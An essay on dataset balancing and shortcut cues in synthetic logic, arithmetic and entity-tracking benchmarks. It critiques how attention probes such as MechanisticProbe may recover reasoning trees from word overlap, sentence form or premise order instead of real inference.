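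A few combinations can't be balanced. SimpleLogic allows a problem to have as many facts as adjectives. In that case, every property the query could ask about is already a fact, so the answer is always true. A designer can only leave such problems out.

### No single feature, or no function at all?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose in *Competency Problems* that no single feature of an example should carry any information about its label. They call a task that meets this standard a competency problem. In a set of film reviews, for example, the word "amazing" should appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, because understanding a review means working out how its words combine.

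They also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a dataset's builder rejects a fraction *r* of the examples in which a feature appears with one of two labels, and draws replacements. The other label's share among examples with that feature is then 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 10%, the share is 52.6%, however large the dataset becomes. A standard significance test can't distinguish this from chance in 100 examples but easily detects it in 10,000, where a model can presumably learn it too.

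Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this standard is too weak and that the obvious way to strengthen it goes too far. In their tiny sentiment training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, as in the code-word dataset by Feng and colleagues, but a model can memorise the pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good".

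One could also balance pairs of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the effect with the XOR function, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Predicting the output therefore requires both inputs. Balancing the pairs means adding each of them again with the opposite output, so even both inputs together no longer predict the output.

A deduction dataset can meet the standard "no single feature predicts the label" and still contain a useful task, but it cannot meet the standard "no function of the features predicts the label" if its labels are correct. The label is a function of the facts, rules and query, and forward chaining computes it. To remove that relationship, a designer would have to include every problem twice, once with the wrong answer.

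For the argument about reasoning trees, the right standard lies between the other two and requires that no function a model can compute without building the tree should predict the answer. This is harder to check than either of the others because it depends on how a function works, not just which features it uses.

### Is complete balancing impossible?

The results so far suggest a general argument against relying on balanced data.

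1. Some cues follow from logic, so a dataset contains them unless its designer works against them.
2. Cues can combine into new cues, so nobody can list them all.
3. Removing many cues together takes too much data.
4. Removing every function that predicts the answer removes the task.
5. Models use the cues that remain.

If all this is right, high accuracy on problems from the training distribution never shows that a model has learned to reason. I think this conclusion mostly holds, but several steps in the argument are weaker than they look.

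The claims about logic and about cost both depend on how the sampler picks its query. The rules-first sampler picks a property at random, so when most properties are provable, most queries are true. A generator could instead derive everything that follows from the facts and rules, then choose with equal probability whether to query a provable or an unprovable property. Each answer would then have a probability of one half for any given facts and rules, so the number of rules, the number of facts and the branching factor would not predict the answer, alone or combined. The designer would only have to discard problems in which all properties are provable or none are. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for problems of this type, drawing the query from the true properties with probability one half.

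This method leaves in place any cue that relates the query to the rules. For example, the number of rules that end in the query's adjective will tend to be higher for provable queries. Selecting examples afterwards to even out proof depth can also bring back some of the old correlations. Building pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers also avoids most of the sampling time. Even without such methods, 200 hours on one processor is a little over eight days, so balancing a single cue is still feasible.

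The number of rules seems to be a feature that the label depends on, since deleting a rule can change the correct answer, whereas replacing one adjective with another throughout a problem cannot. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes such features from those irrelevant to the label, and Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all correlations between single features and labels alike. A designer can therefore require that the number of rules alone carry no information about the label, but not that a model's answer stay the same when the number changes.

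Nobody can list all the cues, but researchers can detect one they hadn't thought of by testing the model on data from another sampler, as Zhang and colleagues did. As cues get more complicated, some stop being shortcuts. For example, a function that checks which rules have all their conditions among the facts is already doing one round of forward chaining.

The point about removing every predictive function applies only to a designer who tries to remove them all. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some correlations and can improve generalisation, and they leave open whether a dataset can have no spurious correlations and still contain enough for a model to learn. They also worry that balancing stops models from learning useful defaults, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. This worry is reasonable for ordinary language but does not apply to SimpleLogic, where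 the adjectives mean nothing.

The last step, about what models learn, may be even stronger than the BERT results suggest. György and colleagues prove that a learner can miss the correct rule even when the answers are balanced and every input is possible. In their example, the learner has to compare the binary numbers in the left and right halves of a string. One candidate rule answers "yes" if the left number is greater, and the other if it is greater or equal. The two rules disagree only when the halves are identical, which happens about once in a million random inputs if the string has 40 digits. According to their theorem, any learner given fewer than about 524,000 random examples has, for at least one of the two rules, at least a one in four chance of failing to identify it.

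This is a serious problem for anyone who needs a model to be right on every input. It matters less for claims about reasoning trees, because a model that confuses "greater" with "greater or equal" is still comparing the two numbers. The theorem shows that balanced answers and full coverage are not enough to rule out a shortcut for deduction that ignores the tree and is almost always right, but it doesn't show that such a shortcut exists.

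### The two-sampler test on later models

György and colleagues repeated the test with a ten-layer transformer that, like most current language models, is decoder-only. They trained two versions from scratch on rules-first problems. One answered directly, and the other first wrote a forward-chaining trace that listed each rule it applied and each new fact. The problems were smaller than in SimpleLogic, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules.

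The model that wrote traces scored 100% on new rules-first problems and 99.9% on labels-first problems. The model that answered directly did much worse on both. So transformers can avoid the failure to transfer, but György and colleagues achieved this by teaching the procedure step by step, not by removing cues from the data.

Models trained on written steps can still learn shortcuts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models that can read their whole reasoning trace with models that solve each subtask in an isolated context. A model that reads the whole trace can fit its training data by using text from outside the current subtask, but this stops working when that text changes. As with the hand-built BERT, the model could learn the correct rule, but a bias towards simplicity leads it to learn the shortcut instead.

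Other studies use SimpleLogic without comparing the two samplers. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) trained 21 models related to BERT, and 19 scored above 90%. They then froze one of these, RoBERTa-large, and trained a small classifier on its output for RuleTaker, the dataset by Clark and colleagues. The classifier scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

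As a control, Pirozelli and colleagues attached the same kind of classifier to a RoBERTa model with no training on logic problems. It scored 61% on SimpleLogic but only 50% on RuleTaker. They attribute the difference to SimpleLogic's restricted logic and language, but a cue such as problem length, which grows with the number of rules, would also explain it.

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on SimpleLogic-style problems with up to 11 steps, in two versions, one with ordinary adjectives and one with random strings of characters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% on the ordinary version and 65% on the random strings. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 100% on both. Small models trained for the paper on proofs of up to seven steps fell from about 90% on the shallowest problems to about 50% on the deepest.

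Rule counts and branching factors probably don't explain GPT-5's result, even though the test didn't vary the sampler. Such cues make an answer more likely but rarely determine it, so a model that relied on them should have made some mistakes in 7,200 problems. But GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, so its score is weak evidence about whether a model that answers directly builds a tree in its attention.

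## Word overlap and sentence form as substitutes for a recovered tree

Structure cues can reveal the tree even in a model that has done no reasoning. MechanisticProbe, the method Hou and colleagues used in 2023 to look for reasoning trees in GPT-2 and LLaMA, offers the easiest way to judge how much this matters in practice. Both models are far less capable than current ones, but the test's weaknesses come from its design and would remain with a better model.

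### How MechanisticProbe reads a tree from attention

Even for a 100-token text, LLaMA's attention maps contain millions of weights, which is too many for a simple probe. Hou and colleagues compress them in four steps.

1. They keep only the attention from the end of the prompt to the earlier text. For GPT-2 this means the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. For LLaMA it means the whole question, and each earlier token gets the largest weight that any token in the question gives it.
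2. They average over the attention heads in each layer.
3. For LLaMA, they average over the tokens in each statement.
4. Also for LLaMA, they drop the layers whose attention the model can do without. In the main ProofWriter experiment, this removes 13 of the 32 layers.

Each ProofWriter statement is represented by 19 numbers, one per remaining layer. One classifier uses these numbers to predict whether a statement is useful, meaning that it belongs to the gold tree. Another receives only the useful statements and predicts the height of each. Facts have height zero, and a rule is one level above the facts it applies to. Both classifiers use the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a statement the most common label among the most similar statements in the training data. The released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), uses eight neighbours.

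The measure of success is the macro-averaged F1 score. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of statements put in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of statements belonging there that the classifier finds). Macro-averaging gives each class equal weight. Hou and colleagues then compare the result, *F*, with the result *F*₀ for the same architecture with random, untrained parameters:

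probing score = (*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀)

A score of zero means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the untrained model's, and a score of one means perfect recovery. On ProofWriter problems with four statements, the usefulness classifier reaches 79.24% for LLaMA and 62.38% for an untrained LLaMA. The trained LLaMA therefore gains 16.86 of a possible 37.62 points, a score of 44.8%.

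### Results on numbers, deduction and science questions

In the simplest task, GPT-2 has to output the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. The leaves of the tree are the k smallest numbers, and the root is the k-th. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each k from one to eight, and all of them scored above 91% on the task. The usefulness scores ranged from 77 to 94 and the height scores from 88 to 98. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 could not do the task, and neither score exceeded 26.

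However, the root here is one of the numbers in the list. A model that copies its answer from the list will probably attend to that number just before writing it, regardless of how it found it, so a high height score is weak evidence that the model follows the tree. The same problem affects a harder version with 64 numbers. As k increased, accuracy fell to about 15% and the height score reached zero at around k = 20, while the usefulness score stayed above 30. Hou and colleagues infer that GPT-2 works in two stages and that the second stage fails first, but a model that gives the wrong answer would not be attending to the right one anyway.

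LLaMA was tested on ProofWriter with four solved examples in the prompt, and also after fine-tuning. The results are for proofs of depth one and are multiplied by 100. The fine-tuned model answered every question correctly.

| Statements | Accuracy, four examples | Usefulness, four examples | Height, four examples | Usefulness, fine-tuned | Height, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 93.34 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
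| 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 83.75 | 40.09 | 96.44 |
| 12 | 90.53 | 26.23 | 77.58 | 32.70 | 93.45 |
| 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 77.85 | 21.07 | 89.31 |
| 20 | 88.38 | 11.10 | 79.99 | 15.84 | 94.11 |
| 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 80.32 | 17.33 | 94.42 |

The usefulness score falls nearly to zero as the number of statements grows, while the height score stays near 80. At 24 statements, the usefulness classifier has a macro-F1 of 53%. If two of the 24 statements are useful, labeling all of them useless scores 48%, so the classifier barely detects which statements the proof needs. Yet LLaMA answers 86% of the questions correctly, and the fine-tuned version answers all of them correctly. Either the models find the answer in some other way, or averaging over all heads hides the attention that matters.

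The last task uses about 1,000 school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) with annotated trees. The usefulness scores were 97.49 for trees of depth one and 96.49 for depth two, and the height scores were 61.73 and 53.40. LLaMA answered only about 56% of the questions correctly, which is odd given that its attention identifies the right statements almost perfectly. The *MechanisticProbe* code seems to include the annotated intermediate conclusions among the statements the model reads. If so, the probe shows that LLaMA's attention distinguishes these conclusions from other sentences, not that LLaMA derived them.

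Hou and colleagues also ran the probe on only the first few layers, then added more. On ProofWriter, the usefulness score levelled off at layer two, while the height score kept rising until the middle layers. They conclude that LLaMA first selects the useful statements and then works out the reasoning step.

### Removing heads and correlating scores

Hou and colleagues removed attention heads from the fine-tuned GPT-2 models to test whether the models use what the probe finds. For each head, they computed the average attention to numbers of each rank and, separately, to each position in the list, then measured the entropy of both distributions. Entropy is low when a head concentrates on a few ranks or positions. Accuracy dropped greatly when they removed the 10% of heads with the lowest entropy over ranks, but changed little when they removed the 40% with the lowest entropy over positions.

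So GPT-2 needs heads that respond to the size of numbers. But any method of finding the k-th smallest number must respond to size, even one that never picks out the k smallest as a group. The experiment also covered only the number task.

The LLaMA analysis instead used 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems each and compared scores across samples. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the usefulness score. The correlation with height is probably the paper's best evidence that the ProofWriter scores reflect something about how the model answers.

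They also negated one unused statement in each problem. Accuracy fell by about ten points in samples with a height score below 0.7 and rose by about four in samples with high scores. This result is harder to interpret, because the *MechanisticProbe* code doesn't seem to do what the paper describes. The loop that should look for an unused statement never runs, so the code always negates the first statement in the problem, even if the proof needs it.

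### What the filter left in the dataset

The gold tree may be only one of several correct trees, so Hou and colleagues removed problems with more than one annotated tree and kept only those of depth zero or one, which make up about 70% of the data.

The researchers explain the limit on depth with an example. Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. A model could first derive that Erin is rough, or it could first combine the two rules into "cold people are white". The two orders give different trees, and they had no way of knowing which one LLaMA would use.

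This precaution is reasonable, but it removes every problem in which one rule's conclusion feeds into another. The ProofWriter results therefore cover only problems that need at most one rule, although the paper is about multi-step reasoning. A designer who wants deeper problems has to make sure every proof needs the same steps.

The filter probably also strengthened a label cue. The code discards every query without a proof and every proof that relies on the absence of a fact, which should leave the same link between "not" and "false" as in the open-world version of ProofWriter. That link could explain why the fine-tuned LLaMA made no mistakes at any depth, although a fine-tuned model may also be able to learn such short deductions properly.

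### Recovering a tree by matching words

Hou and colleagues did not measure how much of their scores word matching could explain. The design of the test is a reason to take that explanation seriously, as a small example problem can show.

- Nora is calm.
- Felix is loud.
- If someone is calm, then they are fair.
- If someone is loud, then they are rude.
- Query: Nora is fair.

As in the problem about Mira and Otto, the useful fact shares its subject with the query, and the useful rule shares its predicate. While the model reads the query, a head that only matches words might give a weight of 0.24 to "Nora" in the first fact and 0.24 to "fair" in the first rule. The average weight per word is then 0.08 for the fact, which has three words, and 0.03 for the rule, which has eight. The other two statements get zero.

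A nearest-neighbour classifier can recover the complete tree from these three values. Zero marks a useless statement, 0.03 a useful rule at height one, and 0.08 a useful fact at height zero. But the head has not applied the rule. Its weights would be the same if the rule were "If someone is fair, then they are calm", which gives no reason to think that Nora is fair.

MechanisticProbe is especially sensitive to such a head. For LLaMA, it reads attention from every word in the question, so it records matches with those words directly. Taking the largest weight also preserves a single strong match that an average over the question would dilute. Hou and colleagues show some awareness of overlap in a footnote, which explains that they average over a statement's tokens because taking the maximum could not separate statements with many overlapping words. Averaging reduces a shared word's influence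 but does not remove it.

Two of their results fit this explanation. The highest usefulness score on ProofWriter, 57.21, is for depth-zero problems, where the query repeats or negates the useful statement. The usefulness score also stops improving at layer two. A model could have found repeated words by then, but that is very early for it to have worked out which rules apply.

The restriction to shallow problems makes word matching more effective. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) includes a deeper ProofWriter problem that asks whether Harry is nice. Harry is kind and smart, smart people are quiet, quiet people are big, and anyone who is kind and big is nice. Two of the five statements in this proof, the rules about smart people and quiet people, share no content words with the query. At least four statements outside the proof contain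 "Harry" or "nice". A head that matches the words of the query would recover this tree badly, but the filter excludes such problems.

### Distractors with the same overlap

A designer can remove the overlap cue by adding distractors that share just as many words with the query. Here is a version with eight statements.

- Nora is calm. Nora is tall. Felix is shy. Felix is loud.
- If someone is calm, then they are fair.
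- If someone is shy, then they are fair.
- If someone is tall, then they are brave.
- If someone is loud, then they are brave.
- Query: Nora is fair.

Two facts now mention Nora, and two rules end in "fair". Marking all four as useful gives a macro-F1 of 0.73, down from 1 in the smaller problem. To do better, a probe needs information about the word "calm", which connects one of the Nora facts to one of the "fair" rules.

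The same eight statements also support the queries "Nora is brave", "Felix is fair" and "Felix is brave". Each of the four queries has its own tree, and each statement is useful for exactly one query. If the dataset includes all four queries, no property of a statement on its own, such as its wording, length or position, can predict whether it is useful. All four queries are true, though, so the dataset also needs false ones.

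In a longer problem, usefulness is harder to predict from word overlap because ProofWriter uses a small set of names and adjectives, so more distractors will usually share a word with the query. Height remains trivial to predict because the height classifier receives only the two useful statements, and one is still a short fact and the other a longer rule. LLaMA's results show the same pattern. If ten of the 22 useless statements in a problem share a word with the query, marking every overlapping statement as useful gives a macro-F1 of about 0.50, close to LLaMA's usefulness score of 0.53.

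LLaMA's scores are about what one would expect from a model that only matches words, so they aren't strong evidence that it does anything more. This doesn't prove that word matching produced the scores, because a model's attention also spreads over more tokens as a text gets longer, which could hide a real tree.

### Height and the form of a sentence

At depth one, the height of a useful statement almost always follows from its form. A fact such as "Harry is kind" has height zero, and a rule such as "Quiet people are big" has height one. Rules in ProofWriter come in several forms, some without "if", but they are easy to tell from facts because they are usually longer and the *MechanisticProbe* code puts all the facts before all the rules.

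A probe that perfectly separated facts from rules would apparently lose some points, but only on depth-one proofs whose rule has two conditions. In these proofs, the code keeps only the first link between a fact and the rule, so the second fact has no link to the rule and the code gives it height one. This looks like a mistake, since both facts should have height zero.

The clearest sign of a problem is the result on two-statement examples, which contain one fact and one rule. Height classifiers score 100% on them for both LLaMA and the untrained model. A network with random parameters has not learned to reason, so the height labels must be recoverable from something like position or length. The formula for the probing score gives 0/0 here, although the paper reports a score of 100.

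With four or more statements, the untrained model's result drops to between 44% and 55%, so the whole difference counts toward LLaMA's probing score. But a trained language model can distinguish facts from rules, and the height score may measure only that ability.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Sentence form should be detectable in the first few layers, but the height score rises until the middle of the network. And if the score measured only sentence form, its correlation with accuracy would have no obvious cause. Samples with many two-condition rules may have both harder questions and more facts with the wrong height, which could explain the correlation, but nobody has checked this. The correlation may also mean that height scores contain some information about the reasoning step, though it can't show how much.

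A dataset needs rules at different heights to separate height from form, so that the probe has to distinguish between rules. This requires proofs of depth two or more, which the filter removed.

### Why an untrained model is not enough

Comparing a model with an untrained copy removes the part of the score that comes from the architecture, the position of statements or the flexibility of the probe. It does not remove the part that comes from word matching or recognizing sentence forms, because models learn both during training. An attention head that links one mention of "Nora" to another would raise the trained model's score but not the untrained baseline's.

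The *MechanisticProbe* code also handles the trained and untrained models differently. The untrained LLaMA receives each problem without the four solved examples. Its probe uses all 32 layers and averages over the question's tokens, while the probe for the trained model takes the maximum over them. These choices could explain some of the difference in scores.

Hou and colleagues call their untrained baseline a control task, citing *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). But a control task in that paper keeps the trained model and changes the labels. In one experiment there, the real task is to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang give each distinct word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy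 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They found that two probes with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in selectivity. On representations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. They also found that comparing accuracy with an untrained baseline can make a model look worse than it is. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network. But its selectivity was 31.4 points on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on memorising words when it used ELMo.

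For reasoning trees, a control task of this kind would mostly test whether the probe can memorise which words tend to be useful. MechanisticProbe would probably pass even if its attention weights came entirely from word matching, since it receives only a few averaged weights and not the words themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation encodes the target property. This doesn't follow when a cue in the dataset coincides with the property, because the representation may encode only the cue.

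A control task with random labels can also make a good probe look bad. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. The paper questions the assumption that a model's representations cannot contain information about random labels. If they can, success on the control task may be partly due to the representations.

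### Baselines built around the cue

A better control for structure cues is to predict the tree from the cues alone. For each statement, the researcher records whether it shares a name or adjective with the query, whether it is a fact or a rule, its length and its position. The same kind of classifier then predicts usefulness and height from these features, with no access to the model. Its macro-F1 can replace the untrained model's in the formula for the probing score. In the four-statement problem about Nora, this baseline is perfect, which makes the formula's denominator zero, so the dataset can't provide evidence for a tree. In the eight-statement problem, the baseline scores about 0.73 on usefulness, so a probe could still score higher by detecting a real tree.

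A researcher can also build the cue into a control task, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does for position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a state is. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps position exactly as informative as before but removes any other link between a state and its label.

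All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they detect more than position. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

For reasoning trees, the researcher would shuffle labels among statements with the same form and overlap with the query. In the eight-statement problem, "Nora is calm" would swap labels with "Nora is tall" half the time. A probe that detects only word matching would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. In depth-one problems, shuffling height labels among rules changes nothing, because every useful rule has height one. The probe's advantage over this control would therefore be zero apart from the mislabelled facts, which again shows that these problems can't test for height.

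Cue-conflicting examples are a more direct test. ProofWriter already has rules about named people, so a designer could write a rule that connects two of them.

- Felix is loud.
- Nora is tall.
- If Felix is loud, then Nora is fair.
- Query: Nora is fair.

Matching words in the query picks out the useless fact "Nora is tall" and misses "Felix is loud", which the proof needs. The researcher should train the probe on ordinary problems and test it on problems like this one, where word overlap conflicts with the proof. If the probe relied on overlap, it will choose the wrong fact more often than chance. Training it on the conflicting problems would make the test uninformative, because the probe could learn to avoid facts that share words with the query.

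Some later work has taken the existence of reasoning trees for granted without such controls. Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, cite Hou and colleagues as having confirmed that large models rely mainly on reasoning rather than memorisation. They then use the influence of each word at each layer to infer how GPT-2 reasons. In their example, Christina and Amy go to a restaurant, Amy gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They compare three methods of finding the relevant parts of the network, which doesn't show whether word identity alone would produce similar influence scores. In the first layer, both occurrences of "Amy" have the same score, and "gave" scores lower than "restaurant". This is unsurprising so early in the network, but it makes that layer's scores poor evidence that the model has identified who did what.

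### When matching words is the reasoning

One objection to calling word matching a shortcut is that the reasoning itself requires it. In the eight-statement problem, one finds the tree by noticing that "calm" occurs both in a fact about Nora and in a rule about being fair, and one applies the rule by matching those two occurrences. If a head does this, it seems unfair to say that the model matched words instead of reasoning.

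The objection is right about that problem. The two descriptions pick out the same statements there, so no baseline could separate them. They pick out different statements when a shared word is not enough for an inference. A designer can replace the useful rule with its converse, "If someone is fair, then they are calm", so that the words still match but the rule no longer supports the conclusion. The designer can also give the rule a second condition that Nora does not meet. A procedure that ignores these differences is using a cue, but one that distinguishes conditions from conclusions, checks every condition and keeps track of the person is applying rules, even if it does so by comparing words.

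It is therefore useful to know which matches a model makes. Attention from the query to the useful statements doesn't show this. Attention from the fact about being calm to the condition of the matching rule would be better evidence, especially if that attention disappeared when the designer reversed the rule. MechanisticProbe can't detect such attention in LLaMA because the method discards all attention between statements.

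*A Implies B* (2024), a study of how transformers solve small logic problems, uses problems that a model can't solve just by following shared symbols. In one problem, K implies D, V implies E, and "D or E" implies A. A separate chain leads from P through T to S. K and P are true, V is false, and the query is A. The model has to write a proof that starts with the relevant fact, which is that K is true.

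None of the facts shares a symbol with the query. Following shared symbols back from A rules out P but leaves both K and V. The proof starts with K because an "or" needs only one true input. If the rule used "and", A would be false, and V would be the fact that proves it. The model therefore has to combine the operator with the truth values to choose the right fact. The symbols come at random from a pool of 80, so their meanings don't help either.

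Nguyen and colleagues also controlled for several cues when they looked for the attention heads responsible for written deductions. Their premises are random letters, and some of their altered prompts move the content of a rule to another rule in the list, so a head can't score well by favouring a particular rule number. Removing the heads they found, about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps to almost zero on their own problems, and reduced the accuracy of the model phi-4 to 41% on ProofWriter. Removing random heads from the same layers reduced accuracy much less.

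One of their tests helps distinguish matching a letter from applying a rule. After selecting a premise, the model must either select another or stop. In the original prompt, a rule needs only the selected premise. In the altered prompt, that rule no longer applies, and a different rule needs both that premise and a second one. The selected letter matches a condition in both prompts, so a match alone is not enough to decide whether to stop. Copying the activations of the relevant heads restored roughly 60% to 85% of the model's original preference for this decision, compared with nearly all of it for choosing a premise or a rule. The heads therefore respond to more than a shared letter, but they account less fully for the decision whether to stop, which depends on checking every condition.

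## Premise order and last mentions as routes around the tree

In proofs of depth two or more, a probe for height has several rules to tell apart. This doesn't help much if the statements always appear in the order the proof uses them, as they do here.

- Ivo is quiet.
- If someone is quiet, then they are tidy.
- If someone is tidy, then they are calm.
- If someone is calm, then they are kind.
- Query: Ivo is kind.

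The statements appear in a fixed order, and each one's height is its line number minus one, so a probe can recover the whole tree from position alone. A baseline that predicts the tree from position would expose this. But the fixed order also makes the problem easier for the model, which can apply each statement to the result of the previous one without searching for the next rule.

### Arithmetic with the steps in order

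In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on problems like this one.

- a = 6 + 2
- b = a − 3
- c = 4 + b
- What is c?

The arithmetic is modulo 23, so every number fits in a single token. Each step after the first combines the previous variable with a new number. The generator chooses plus or minus with equal probability and also chooses whether the variable comes before or after the sign. Training problems have one to five steps, and the model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

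When the steps always came in the order of calculation, the model scored 100% on new problems of up to five steps, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. To find out how, Lin and colleagues copied activations between runs on slightly different problems. The effect of changing the first number moved through the text one step at a time as it went up the layers. When they changed the numbers in the first two steps but kept the second step's result the same, the effect mostly faded after the second step.

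They also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step is six tokens long, and the model failed completely with a six-token window. Its accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous step.

Interventions like these are needed because a model can represent an intermediate result without being able to use it. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) decoded the intermediate result of two-step questions 92% of the time from a model that could not yet answer new questions of that kind.

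There is good evidence that the model of Lin and colleagues computes one result after another, but much less that it identifies which result each step needs. The variable in a step always comes from the step before, and Lin and colleagues point out that the model does not need to track variables. Changing the last step to "c = 4 + a" would test whether it does. The right answer would then be 12, but a model that always uses the previous result would answer 9.

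### A sum that ignores the variables

Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on problems with the steps in random order. Accuracy on five-step problems fell to between 37% and 43%, and it made little difference whether the test problems were in forward, reverse or random order. The number of steps that subtracted a variable, as in "3 − a", mattered far more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on randomly ordered problems.

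| Steps | No subtracted variables | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 73 | 26 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 23 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 5 | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Guessing would score about 4%, so the model has essentially no ability to solve five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables.

In the problem above, substituting each variable gives c = 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. The model probably gets this answer by adding up all the numbers, each with the sign in front of it, without working out *a* or *b*. Shuffling the steps doesn't change the result, since 4 + 6 + 2 − 3 is also 9.

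If the second step is changed to "b = 3 − a", *a* is still 8, so *b* is −5 and *c* is −1, which is 22 modulo 23. The shortcut gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, which is wrong because the minus sign applies to all of *a*, so both the 6 and the 2 should have been negative.

In general, a number changes sign once for every subtracted variable between it and the root of the tree. A model can't get the signs right without knowing which numbers lie below which variables. When the steps are out of order, it has to follow the variable names to find out.

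Activation patching on three-step problems supports this explanation. Lin and colleagues ran it on a larger, pretrained GPT-2 because the models trained from scratch were so inaccurate. When no step subtracted a variable, only the activations at the numbers and at the output mattered. When a step had the form "3 − a", the activation at the variable mattered too.

The overall score of about 40% depends heavily on the generator. Each step after the first has a one in four chance of subtracting a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems contain no subtracted variable, and these problems account for most of the correct answers. If the generator had always put the variable first, the same shortcut would have scored about 90%, and a researcher might well have concluded that the model could reason in any order.

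Lin and colleagues conclude that models trained on shuffled steps rely on the shortcut and that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw. Their smallest model fits this conclusion, but their results with more data support it less clearly. They trained the pretrained GPT-2 on 500,000 different five-step templates, and on randomly ordered problems it scored 95% with two subtracted variables, 81% with three and 44% with four. The shortcut would score close to chance on all of these, so the model must have learned something better. Only one in 256 five-step problems has four subtracted variables, so the 44% may partly reflect too few training examples. A lack of examples can't explain why the smallest model scored 3% with two subtracted variables, because about a fifth of five-step problems have exactly two.

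Large language models from 2024 showed the same weakness when they had to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It scored higher on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a problem needs.

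### Last mentions in the Boxes data

A similar shortcut exists in a dataset where order is supposed to matter. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduces the Boxes dataset. Each problem describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives up to twelve operations that add, remove or move objects. The model has to list the contents of one box after these operations.

Kim and Schuster built Boxes because they had found shortcuts in an earlier dataset about beakers of coloured liquid. A probe had recovered the correct state of about 76% of the beakers from the internal representations of two language models. But most beakers either had not changed or had been emptied. The probe identified the correct state for 86.8% of these, but for only 3.1% of the remaining eighth of the data, which requires combining the initial state with the operations.

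To avoid this, they left out any operation that empties a box and required that no single word or phrase predict the answer. Juran and colleagues audited the base version of Boxes and found that it still has a shortcut. The last sentence that names an object always gives that object's final location. In a small example, the key starts in Box 1, the cup starts in Box 2, and Box 3 is empty.

1. Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2.
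2. Move the key and the cup from Box 2 to Box 3.
3. Move the cup from Box 3 to Box 1.

Suppose the question is what Box 3 contains. The key is last mentioned in the second move, which puts it in Box 3. The cup is last mentioned in the third move, which puts it in Box 1. So Box 3 contains the key, and the first move and the initial state are irrelevant.

The number of operations on a box therefore also overstates how much reasoning it takes to find its contents. Juran and colleagues found that for 94% of boxes touched by five or more operations, the answer depends on fewer operations than that.

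Kim and Schuster also made a harder version, with an operation that moves the contents of a box without naming them. Only the second move in the example has to change to fit this version.

1. Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2.
2. Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 3.
3. Move the cup from Box 3 to Box 1.

The answer is still the key, but the last sentence to name the key now puts it in Box 2, so a solver using the last-mention rule would wrongly conclude that Box 3 is empty. A solver has to know that the key was in Box 2 when the second move happened. Swapping the first two moves leaves Box 3 empty, although the last mention of each object stays the same.

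On this version, the last-mention rule scores 82% after one operation and 54% after five or more. This is a big improvement, but a model that scores 54% on the longest problems may still not be tracking anything. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) goes further with a version in which no move names its objects and only half the boxes are filled, so each object goes through more operations.

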